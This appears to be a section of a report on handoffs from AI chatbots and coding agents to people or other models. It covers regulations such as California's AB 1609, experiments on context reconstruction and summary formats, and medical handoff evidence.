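General-purpose chatbots often have no employee who can join the conversation. They usually refer users who appear to be at risk of suicide to outside services. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT directs these users to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. The counselor who answers receives no information from the chat.

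OpenAI had people review some conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others. The reviewers could ban an account or contact the police, but they did not take over the conversation, so this was not an escalation in the sense used here.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Under the law, SB 243, the protocol must include referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they issued, but that count will not measure how many users called or got an answer.

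A referral can be better than a live transfer because crisis lines have trained counselors, which AI companies generally lack, and because a transfer set off by a false alarm would expose a private conversation to a stranger. But a referral leaves the next step to someone who may be in no condition to take it. A chatbot could make that step easier by offering to place the call and, with the user's permission, pass on a short summary of the conversation.

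### California's 15-minute rule

Some governments have begun to regulate how easily customers can reach a person. California's governor signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, for customers whose account address is in California.

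The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires these businesses to offer a simple way to ask for an employee during regular business hours. After a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to set a specific time within one business day for an employee to call or connect. Pharmacies may instead return a phone call within one business hour. A chatbot that is failing to help does not have to bring in a person unless the customer asks.

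The law also limits waiting after the customer has reached an employee. The business must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total time in holds, waits and escalation queues to one hour. Emails, web forms and voicemail messages do not start the 15-minute clock.

A company meets the "good faith" standard if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable methods designed to achieve compliance. A company that staffed sensibly for a 15-minute wait might therefore be within the law even on a day when customers waited 25 minutes. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control.

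Only public prosecutors, not customers, can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Whether this matters to a company with $500 million in revenue depends on how courts count violations, which the law does not specify. Leaving 1,000 customers waiting could cost almost $10 million if each customer counted as a separate violation, but no more than $10,000 if a whole month of failures counted as one.

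Several kinds of service are exempt:

- telephone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules;
- communications lines reserved for employees or for dealings between businesses;
- hospitals, when the communication concerns health care, including appointments and billing;
- consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit reports.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Bankers Association and TechNet opposed the bill. InternetWorks, a group representing internet companies, argued in comments quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee that one set of rules could not suit a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace, and that companies might drop useful chatbots to avoid the cost of providing people. It also objected to compulsory phone support because it can be slower and less secure than an online tool when a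 customer has to prove their identity, and warned that the time limits would push employees to put speed ahead of solving the problem.

A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members have an interest in keeping customer-service jobs, sponsored the bill. A coalition of unions replied that chatbots often get stuck in loops and give stock answers to complicated problems, and that customers lose hours of work time as a result. They added that failing to reach a pharmacist could affect someone's health. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, made a similar argument about housing, utilities and travel. The committee's analysis, which opens by saying that "everybody hates" these chatbots, noted that the bill did not ban them and covered only very large companies.

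The final text weakens some of the objections. A company that has no phone service on January 1, 2027 does not have to create one if customers can promptly reach an employee another way, and the definition of "services" excludes any that offer a free option. The worry about rushed employees is harder to dismiss. In the queueing example, even the shared queue misses the 15-minute target, and shortening conversations would be the cheapest way to meet it. But companies can also hire more people or offer appointments, which give employees time to prepare.

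AB 1609 regulates access to an employee and waiting time, but it does not require the company to pass the conversation to the employee. A large hotel chain would meet its duty to connect if it put the customer with the double booking through after 14 minutes, even if the employee then asked, "How can I help you today?" The employee could put the customer on hold to read the 14 messages, and the law would limit only the length of the hold. The 15-minute limit may encourage companies to connect customers before anyone has looked at their case.

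### New York's proposal and the European rules

New York City has proposed a broader rule. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to companies of any size that do business in the city. It would cover systems in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that this includes phone menus as well as AI chatbots. Companies would have to disclose the automation at the start and could not keep sending people to menus that did not address their problem. Fines would be $525 for the first violation, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 for each later one.

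Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes the rule as requiring businesses to connect people to an employee quickly when a chatbot cannot fulfill their request. The details in Brinsa (2026), *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, are less strict. The city would presume that a business with no route to a person was breaking the rule, but the business could try to prove otherwise. The standard route would be a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a contact form, an email address or a callback within a stated time.

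New York would do more than California to find out what happens to these customers. Businesses would have to count the conversations resolved without a transfer and the conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include a customer who returns the next day with the same problem, so it could expose a chatbot that seems successful only because people give up. Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, points out that the logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue, but would not show whether the person fixed the problem.

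The rule was still a proposal on November 17, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) reports that the city accepted public comments until December, so the final version may differ.

The European Union has no general deadline for connecting a customer to a person. In *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen v Amazon EU* (Case C-649/17, 2019), the Court of Justice held that EU consumer law did not always require a seller to provide a phone line, as long as customers could contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. A German consumer federation had complained that Amazon, which offered a callback service and online chat, did not make its phone number clear enough. The court did not have to decide whether a chatbot with no human staff would be enough.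 EU lawmakers have since required online sellers to give a phone number and an email address.

The EU goes further for financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. From June 19, 2026, Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives customers using an online tool such as a chatbot the right to request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases". The intervention is meant to help the customer understand the contract, so the person who steps in has to be able to explain it. A hotel guest waiting for a refund has no such right under this directive, because a room booking is not a financial service.

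## What it costs to reconstruct the context

Suppose the hotel chain has connected the customer with the double booking to an employee who can approve $240. Issuing the refund takes a minute, but the employee first has to recover the task state. A developer who inherits half-finished code from a coding agent has the same job with different material. Either way, the work has five parts:

| Part | Hotel employee | Developer |
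|---|---|---|
| Finding the record | Opens the chat, the booking and the payment log, which may be in three systems | Locates the agent's log and the files it changed |
| Reading it | Goes through the 14 messages | Goes through commands, edits and test results |
| Checking it against the real state | Confirms that the second booking is cancelled and no refund has gone out | Reruns the tests and inspects the files |
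| Inferring why | Works out that the bot stopped because of its $100 limit, not because it suspected fraud | Works out whether an odd edit was a fix, an experiment or a mistake |
| Asking the user again | Asks the customer to confirm which booking to keep | Asks whoever requested the change what they meant |

Saving time on one part of reconstructing the context often adds time to another. An employee who skips the transcript has to ask the customer more questions, which takes up the customer's time too. A developer who trusts the log without checking it saves time only if the log is right.

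Checking what an agent did can be slow even when the record is complete. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts find the decisive mistake in each of 184 logs of failed tasks. If an agent had searched the web and failed to find an answer, the experts had to open the same websites to see whether the answer was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

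### Resuming a task and inheriting one

Psychologists have studied a related delay, the time people need to resume a task after an interruption. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, call it the resumption lag and measure it from the end of the interruption to the first action in the original task. In their experiment, 96 students played a planning game that involved supplying tanks with fuel and ammunition. Another task interrupted each student 30 times, for 30 to 45 seconds each time. The students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move afterwards, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between moves.

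Altmann and Trafton attribute the delay to memory. They argue that a person's goals fade while attention is elsewhere, and something on the screen has to bring them back. To test this, they warned the students two to eight seconds before each interruption and blanked the screen during the warning for half the students. With an eight-second warning, students who could still see the game resumed faster, presumably because they had time to link their plans to what was on the screen. With two or four seconds, seeing the game made no difference, and the effect across all the experiments was marginally significant.

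Other experiments fit this account. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving a puzzle and found that they resumed faster if they had been able to note visual cues beforehand, but more slowly if those cues had changed during the interruption. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that longer and more demanding interruptions led to longer delays before people resumed the task.

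An on-call receiver has no memory of the task. An employee who had dealt with the booking would remember the rest of it on reading "refund pending, $240", but someone new would need those words explained too. The few seconds in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how long an on-call receiver needs, which depends on how much there is to learn.

Users who return to a background agent still know the goal, but the agent may have changed the files or web pages that would have reminded them where they left off. If the puzzle results apply here, those changes could make it harder to resume even the parts users once understood.

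### Taking over half-finished code

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured context reconstruction by interrupting coding agents and giving their work to other AI models rather than to people. Using models let them repeat the same takeover many times, changing only what the successor received.

The researchers used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests that check each solution. The benchmark's difficulty ratings for these tasks range from 15 minutes to four hours of work. A Qwen model started each task, and they saved its work at up to three points: after its first edit to the program, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 tasks reached the third point, so there were 181 handoff points in all.

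At each point, a successor received the original task and the files as the first model had left them. It also received one of four kinds of context:

- nothing more;
- the full log of the first model's actions and their results;
- a free-form summary;
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result and what remained uncertain.

Three small models acted as successors in a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of steps they took, counting both actions and the results returned, and the share of tasks they solved.

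| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 41 steps, 52.5% | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 42.5% solved | 21 steps, 49.2% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 steps, 34.3% solved | 73 steps, 49.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Full logs cut the median number of steps by 57% to 59%, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The reduction is less certain when each run is compared with its files-only counterpart. For Gemma with structured notes, that comparison is compatible with a reduction of 1% to 18%. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

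Further tests showed the same general pattern. When Qwen repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each, context reduced its median steps by 43% to 59%. KC and Budathoki also tested all nine combinations of which of the three models started the tasks and which took over, and full logs saved steps in every combination.

Gains in solved tasks were smaller and less even. Full logs raised the solve rate of all three successors by 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes clearly helped only Devstral, by 9 to 11 points, while the gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

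Much of Devstral's improvement with summaries came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the handoff points, the first model had already fixed the problem, but the successor did not know it. With only the files, Devstral ended up with a working fix in 77% of those cases. It spoiled nearly a quarter of the fixes, the same kind of mistake as issuing a refund twice. With a summary, it kept 98% of them, which accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summaries. At the 110 points where the problem still needed fixing, summaries raised its success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%.

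### Why a failed repair is costly to inherit

Tasks handed off after a failed test and a new edit took the most work to continue. When the successor had only the files, the median was 122 steps for Qwen, 63 for Gemma and 191 for Devstral, compared with 101, 49 and 169 after the first edit. The files show the latest code, but not which test the first model ran, how it failed or what the new edit was meant to fix. The successor has to rerun the test to learn this, and may first retry the idea that already failed.

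The tasks themselves may explain part of the difference. The first model reached this point only on tasks where it had failed a test, and those were probably harder than average. But full logs also helped two of the successors more at this point than after a first edit, raising the success rate by 13 points instead of 1 for Qwen and by 19 instead of 11 for Devstral.

Notes could also mislead. KC and Budathoki found cases in which a summary gave a general account but left out the exact test command that the successor needed, and others in which the successor kept following a mistaken explanation. With full logs, some successors spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence. In one task, only the full log led to a solution, and in another only the structured notes did.

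### Switching to a stronger or weaker model

KC and Budathoki used models of similar size. *The Handoff Tax* instead examined switches between cheap, weaker models and expensive, stronger ones, again with AI models as the receivers. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and switched in both directions, at one of seven points. There were 58,000 runs in total, including those without a switch.

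The receiver always kept the edited files. It also got the full log, a summary by the model that was leaving, a summary by the model that was taking over, or no history at all. These are the average results for switches from the cheap model to the expensive one, on tasks that lasted long enough for a switch:

| Approach | Claude: solved, cost per task | GPT: solved, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
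| Expensive model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full log | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch with cheap model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Switch with expensive model's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Switch with edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Discard the work and restart | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

Even with the full log, the expensive model closed less than half of the quality gap between it and the cheaper model. For Claude, discarding the unfinished attempt and restarting with Opus would have solved more tasks than continuing and cost less, even after paying for the discarded attempt. For GPT, restarting would have solved more tasks but cost more. The restart figures are calculated from separate runs of the cheaper and more expensive models.

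Much of the extra cost arises because an agent's context goes back into the model at every step, so a long log makes each step more expensive. Each Claude step after the switch cost 2.2 times as much with the full log as with the cheap model's summary. A person might read a log only once, so this part of the cost does not apply to human receivers.

The lower success rate might carry over to human experts. *The Handoff Tax* suggests that the weaker model's wrong turns may draw the stronger one into a bad approach. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only about one point. A human expert who reads a bot's mistaken diagnosis could be misled in the same way, although this experiment can't show whether that happens.

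Switching from the stronger model to the weaker one worked better. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it took over from Opus with the full log, compared with 54.6% alone, and the cost per task rose only from $0.41 to $0.51. Luna's success rate rose from 63.6% to 81.0% when it took over from Sol, but the cost rose from $0.05 to $0.41. In this direction, removing the history lowered success to 60.9% for Haiku and 75.4% for Luna. Without the history, Haiku needed 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary from Opus, and Luna needed twice as many as with a summary from Sol, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

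This helps explain why full logs raised success in KC and Budathoki's experiment but lowered it when a stronger model took over. A history seems more useful when the receiver could not easily have done better without it. The kind of task also matters. On 200 difficult web-search questions, escalating from Luna to Sol with the full log recovered almost all of Sol's advantage in quality. But the inherited searches only reduced Sol's steps from 33.4 to 30.4, and switching still cost more than restarting.

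*The Handoff Tax* also tested whether the departing model or the one taking over should write the summary. The departing model has done the work, but the one taking over might be better at picking out what it needs. For Claude, summaries by the departing model led to more solved tasks, by 2.2 points when switching to Opus and 3.0 when switching to Haiku. For GPT, there was no clear difference in success. In both families, switching to the expensive model cost less when the cheap model wrote the summary, presumably because the expensive one then did not have to process the full log.

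### How long a person would take to read it

A person taking over a task would have far more to read with the full log than with structured notes. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the successor's first prompt had a median length of 7,200 characters with only the files, 10,000 with structured notes and 87,000 with the full log.

Assume that a word takes up six characters, including the space, and that a person reads 240 words a minute. Then

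reading time in minutes = characters / (6 × 240).

The full log would take about 55 minutes to read, and the structured notes about two minutes. One in ten of the prompts with a full log had more than 150,000 characters, or an hour and three-quarters of reading, and the longest would have taken about five and a half hours.

The assumed reading speed suits ordinary prose. Code in the logs takes longer to understand, while developers can skip repeated file listings and search directly for the last failed test. But even a tenth of the estimated reading time would leave a customer in a live handoff waiting for more than five minutes. The format that saved models the most steps may be unusable for a person who has to act soon, unless they already know what to look for.

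This difference also affects when an AI should escalate. Suppose an employee's time costs $30 an hour and reading is the only cost of the handoff. The full log then costs about $27.50 to read, and the notes cost $1. Suppose also that a failure costs $60 and the employee succeeds 95% of the time with either format. The AI should then hand over the task when its own chance of success is below 49% if the employee will read the log, or below 93% if the employee will read the notes.

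Customer-service chats are usually much shorter. In the Alibaba data studied by Wang and colleagues, chats averaged about 14 messages and 202 words, which would take less than a minute to read at the same speed. The hotel employee would probably spend longer checking the booking and the payment than reading the chat.

### Measurements of people reading agent logs

Researchers have measured how long people take to find errors in agents' logs, which requires reading and inference similar to a receiver's. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on their 184 logs, or about 27 minutes of expert time per log. In the first round, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with debugging experience label the errors in 148 logs. They found 841, more than five per log on average, so a receiver may have several mistakes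 to trace.

The 27-minute figure is about half the 55-minute estimate, but it measures a different job. Zhang and colleagues' experts had to find the decisive mistake in each log, which a receiver may not need to do. But they did not have to finish the task, repair anything or deal with a waiting customer.

Longer logs can be impractical to read in full, even for researchers. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by web-search agents averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The researchers judged it "prohibitively slow" to read each run whole, so Claude Opus 4.6 first marked the passages where something might have gone wrong. People then checked these marks against the log and could correct or reject them.

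People can read the whole record and still disagree about what happened. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the step that had caused each failure, using AI-written activity summaries to navigate the logs. When two students examined the same log, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The person taking over a task can sometimes continue without knowing the original cause. But if they need to undo the mistake, a disagreement of 20 steps could mean undoing good work or leaving the error in place.

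### Measurements in customer service

The best direct measurement from live service comes from Taobao, where *Generative AI in Action* analyzed about 2.56 million chats that employees took over after a chatbot failed to resolve the problem. Confirming the customer's issue took an average of 35.5 seconds from the start of the employee's chat, or about 8% of the 466-second total.

The sample is large and the times come from company records, but they cover only part of the work of reconstructing the context. An employee who knows that the customer wants a refund may still have to find out later whether the seller has approved it. The employees could also see the customer's order history and earlier contacts beside the chat. The chatbot chose from a fixed set of suggestions, so it probably left less unfinished work than an agent that can cancel bookings and make promises.

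The same study tested whether an AI assistant could shorten this stage by suggesting a diagnosis and a solution. Alibaba gave the assistant to about half of 5,940 employees, chosen at random. Access reduced identification time by 8.2%, or about three seconds. Many employees ignored the suggestions, and the researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have reduced the time by 32.3%. Some of that reduction would also have been possible without a previous chatbot, because employees have to diagnose the problem in any chat.

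Even after identifying the problem, the employees often had to recall where a chat stood, because they had 2.7 chats open at once on average and spent about three minutes of each chat working on others. An on-call receiver who has just learned the task state can therefore also face a resumption lag each time they return to the chat.

Total handling time is a less precise measure. In Wang and colleagues' later experiment, chats that passed from an AI agent to its supervisor lasted 9.5% to 40.8% longer than similar chats handled entirely by people. The total time includes the AI's part of the conversation and the time needed to calm angry customers, so reconstruction could account for only some of the increase.

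Evidence on how often customers have to repeat themselves comes mainly from surveys by companies that sell customer-service software. One of these, Twilio's *Inside the Conversational AI Revolution* (2025), found that only 15% of 4,800 consumers had experienced a seamless handoff from AI to a person. The other 85% didn't necessarily have a bad handoff, since some may never have been handed off at all, and "seamless" could refer to the wait as much as to the context.

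A later Twilio survey covered repetition more directly. According to TechTarget Japan's *「また同じ説明か」 消費者の半数が離脱するAIチャットbotの“記憶喪失”* (2026), 54% of 351 Japanese consumers said they had had to repeat information they had already given in a conversation with an AI chatbot, while 83% of 34 Japanese business leaders said their chatbot recognized returning customers and could refer to earlier exchanges. The article presents this as a problem of handoffs to people, but the consumers' answers also cover repetition to the chatbot itself, and the leaders may not have run the services those consumers used. Both surveys are weak evidence, and neither measured how much time the repetition took.

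### Developers and the option of starting again

Most of the evidence about developers who continue an agent's code comes from their own descriptions. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), one developer complained of spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers had to keep up their understanding of code they had not written by following the agent as it worked and reviewing the results. One said that an agent in a long session "starts building on its own previous assumptions". A developer who notices this late has to trace the assumption back through several fixes. These accounts show where the effort goes but not how long it takes, and they come from people who were supervising the agent, not from on-call staff receiving an escalation.

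Some developers discard the agent's work instead of reconstructing its context. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes an experienced practitioner who removes any agent-written code that they do not understand. This resembles the restart that worked well for Claude in *The Handoff Tax*. The option to start over limits how much time is worth spending on reconstruction. A developer who could write a fix from scratch in 30 minutes has little reason to spend 55 minutes reading an agent's half-finished attempt.

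The option requires a clean starting point to return to. Developers usually have one because their tools keep earlier versions of the code, but the hotel employee doesn't, since the bot has already made its promise to the customer.

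## What a handoff summary should contain

The hotel employee can't start the task over, so the bot has to pass on enough for the employee to continue it. Each way of doing that leaves the receiver a different job:

| What the receiver gets | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|
| No context | Ask the customer to explain everything again and look up what the bot changed |
| Full transcript | Read all of it and work out which statements still hold |
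| Highlighted keywords | Guess how the words were connected |
| Free prose | Read the whole account to find one fact |
| Fixed fields | Look under the right label, and remember that something important may not fit any of them |
| Short summary linked to the transcript | Read the summary and decide which statements to check |

Fixed fields are labeled slots, such as "promises", that appear in every summary. Their main advantage over prose is that they make omissions visible. If a prose summary doesn't mention a promise, the employee can't tell whether the bot made none or the summary left it out. If the field reads "Promises: none", the employee knows the bot made none, as long as the entry is accurate.

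### Joining a conversation midway

In *Optimal Summaries for Enabling a Smooth Handover in Chat-Oriented Dialogue*, Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022) compared seven formats for showing someone the earlier part of a chat, using 560 people working in pairs. They took 20 casual text chats in Japanese and cut each off at two points. One member of each pair read the whole chat up to the cut. The other saw it in one of the seven formats, which ranged from a single message to the whole chat. After three minutes of reading, the two continued the conversation for 20 messages. Each pair did this twice, which gave 80 conversations per format.

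The partner who had read the whole chat gave the ratings in the table. The last column counts labels for errors made by the person who joined, in a sample of ten conversations per format.

| What the person joining saw | Average characters | Fit with the conversation (out of 5) | Consistency (out of 5) | Error labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 47 | 4.19 | 4.24 | 59 |
| Prose summary and last message | 89 | 4.54 | 4.40 | 7 |
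| Keywords and last message | 76 | 4.29 | 4.16 | 39 |
| Last message | 45 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 6 |
| Last three messages | 131 | 4.54 | 4.41 | 23 |
| Last five messages | 210 | 4.66 | 4.64 | 9 |
| Whole chat | 486 | 4.66 | 4.38 | 12 |

The last five messages were rated significantly better than the prose summary on fit and significantly better than keywords on consistency. The other differences in ratings could be due to chance. The people who joined rated their own performance about the same with every format, so people receiving a handoff may not notice which format helps them.

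The error counts are rough. They come from only 35 awkward messages, though five people labeled each one, and people who saw the last three messages made more errors than those who saw only the last one. But there was a large gap between the two groups given a prose summary. People who saw only the summary often repeated what someone had already said or ignored what their partner had just asked for, while people who also saw the last message rarely did. A summary of the whole chat can leave out what a person needs to reply.

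In these short chats, the last five messages made up 29% to 56% of the conversation, and nobody had a task to finish. In the hotel chat, the last five of 14 messages might include the promised refund but not the identity check.

*Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover* (2022), by the same two researchers, looked at conversations with a practical goal. Four operators worked in two pairs, and each pair posed as a single animated character on video calls. The partners traded places every two minutes and passed each other a handwritten note, making 240 handoffs in 60 ten-minute conversations. Some conversations were small talk, while in others the operator helped the user plan a trip to Slovenia or choose a vacuum cleaner.

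Nobody told the operators how to write the notes, so the format they settled on suggests what they needed. Their first notes were loose jottings, but later they wrote each question or remark next to its reply, joined by an arrow. For trips and vacuum cleaners, they also listed labeled facts, such as the length of stay or the budget, so they could quickly see what they still had to ask. One operator said that she read only the last line of the note before speaking and went back to the rest after her first reply. This fits the first experiment, in which the last message mattered so much.

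Even so, many handoffs went badly. Operators repeated questions, and one told a user that he wasn't fond of sweets after his partner had agreed that chocolate was delicious. Operators apologized for a bad connection significantly more often in the ten seconds after a switch. In at least one case, the operator was only pretending not to hear because they had no idea what to say. Although the operators had designed the notes themselves, they found sales conversations the hardest to hand over smoothly.

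Both experiments predate the spread of chatbots built on language models, and people wrote all the prose summaries and notes. The person taking over probably still needs to know what the customer just said. Yamashita and Higashinaka recommended the last five messages partly because software could copy them without composing anything. Language models can now write summaries quickly, so a summary with the last message attached, which also did well, has become a practical choice.

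### What customer-service staff asked for

In Vassilakopoulou, Haug and colleagues' *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (2022), staff at Norway's labor and welfare agency described how they took over chats from its chatbot, Frida, which passed on about one in five inquiries. The employee's software sent a message asking the citizen to wait a minute, and the employee then skimmed the transcript to find out what the citizen had asked, what Frida had answered and what misunderstanding had led to the transfer. One employee said a quick summary of the questions would be better than reading the whole log, but the researchers did not test whether a summary would save time.

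Poser, Singh and Bittner, in *Hybrid Service Recovery* (2021), interviewed six people who had handled customer requests or developed service chatbots. They combined the answers with earlier research into five design principles, under which a chatbot should:

- follow the conversation well enough to hand over at a suitable moment;
- identify the type of request and then ask questions that fit it, step by step;
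- admit when it does not understand, and let the customer ask for a person at any time;
- start the handoff itself when it reaches a set limit, such as three failed suggestions;
- give the employee a clearly structured account drawn from both the chat and the company's records.

The last principle is about the summary, but the summary's quality also depends on what the chatbot asked, since a bot that never asks for a booking number can't pass one on. Poser and colleagues then showed a scripted mock-up to five service workers. Most of them thought the most important information was the identity of the customer or product and the content of the request.

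Poser (2023), in *Hybrid Service Delivery*, then tested a working handoff screen based on three further principles, which were drawn from psychological theory and interviews with six service workers. The principles were to show little information at first and offer more on request, to make the customer, product and problem prominent, and to arrange everything so that the employee could use it quickly. The screen had three boxes, for the customer, the case and the product, each with a button for details.

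Ten people with experience in online service used the screen to take over a simulated chat about a laptop battery that wouldn't charge. All ten proposed a suitable solution, but eight repeated at least one question the chatbot had already asked. The bot's suggested solutions were behind the details button, and nine participants said these should have been visible immediately. Most participants opened the details only after writing to the customer. Half of them sent a greeting after an average of 33 seconds and dealt with the problem in a later message. The other half took 86 seconds to write a single message that did both.

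A details button works for information that employees know they need. An employee who doesn't know that the bot has already suggested a fix has no reason to look for it, so past attempts belong on the first screen. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Intercom's summary shows the employee what the AI attempted. A link suits the transcript better. Four of Poser's participants wanted the transcript to reassure themselves about the request, while another four were happy to rely on the summary or open the transcript only when needed.

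Poser had no comparison group, so the test can't show whether the screen saved time. These studies concern earlier chatbots, which mostly answered standard questions and processed routine requests. This may be why the people interviewed asked for the customer's problem and the bot's suggestions but didn't mention promises. Employees who take over from an agent that can cancel a booking and commit the company to a refund need to know what it promised, which the employees in these studies rarely needed.

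*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a more recent source, supports putting the request first. Its checklist for grading support summaries includes an item on whether the summary states the customer's issue and request at the very beginning and includes everything the customer has already tried. This item covers only completeness, and graders are instructed to disregard wrong names, dates and numbers when scoring it, so accuracy needs a separate check.

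### The I-PASS handoff in medicine

Hospital doctors take over one another's patients at every change of shift, and medicine has the best evidence that a standard handoff can prevent mistakes. I-PASS, a widely used format, has five parts:

- **Illness severity:** whether the patient is stable, needs close watching or is unstable.
- **Patient summary:** why the patient is in the hospital, what has happened so far and the current plan.
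- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do, and by when.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a program built around I-PASS in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). They compared 10,740 patient admissions at nine children's hospitals from before and after doctors in training began using it.

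| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The change in unpreventable harm was small enough to be due to chance, which suggests the patients had not simply become healthier. Spoken handoffs took only slightly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

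The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements in care during the same period could explain part of the decline in errors. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The program also included workshops, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so the results support the program as a whole but can't show how much the five parts contributed, together or individually. A doctor receiving a spoken handoff can also question the departing colleague, while a hotel employee may get a written summary from a bot that has already stopped.

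In a later study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI wrote the handoff. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a version of AMIE, Google's medical system, that was barred from giving patients individual medical advice. AMIE interviewed each patient by text and wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A primary care doctor then reviewed the note, could edit it, and made the decision. The researchers call this oversight, but the doctor did not watch the interview and had to rely on the record, much like an on-call clinician receiving a handoff.

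The note followed a standard medical format called SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and observations), assessment and plan. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did the same job as AMIE under the same rule, in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Raters preferred AMIE's interviews and notes, and the final decisions were better when the reviewing doctor worked from AMIE's notes. Reviewing took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients without advising them.

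All the groups used the same format, so the study can't show that SOAP notes are better than other kinds. It does suggest that an AI can write a note that an expert can act on without having seen the conversation. The notes have to reach the expert in time, which did not always happen in the earlier AMIE study in Boston.

A SOAP note separates what the patient said and what someone measured from the writer's conclusions, so the reader can accept the facts and reject the diagnosis. The structured notes that KC and Budathoki gave to coding agents similarly put recorded facts in the first part and the previous agent's interpretation and advice in the second, so a person reading one knows which part to question first.

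### Fixed fields compared with recent messages

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compared summary formats directly in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, using AI models as the receivers. Their test, HSC-Bench, published in October 2026, has 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the receiver has to find the code relevant to a software problem that another agent has started investigating. The other 739 are synthetic tasks that the receiver has to continue. It may need to keep to choices a user has already made, report on an order whose address the first agent has updated, or keep a progress report on unfinished code.

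Six models took over from the same points. Each received either the most recent part of the transcript or an equally long set of structured notes, which listed facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, aiming for 1,600 to 1,800 characters, which a person could read in a little over a minute. On the 739 continuation tasks, the models were also tested with the full history. The table shows how often each model met every requirement of a continuation task:

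| Receiver | Recent transcript | Structured notes | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
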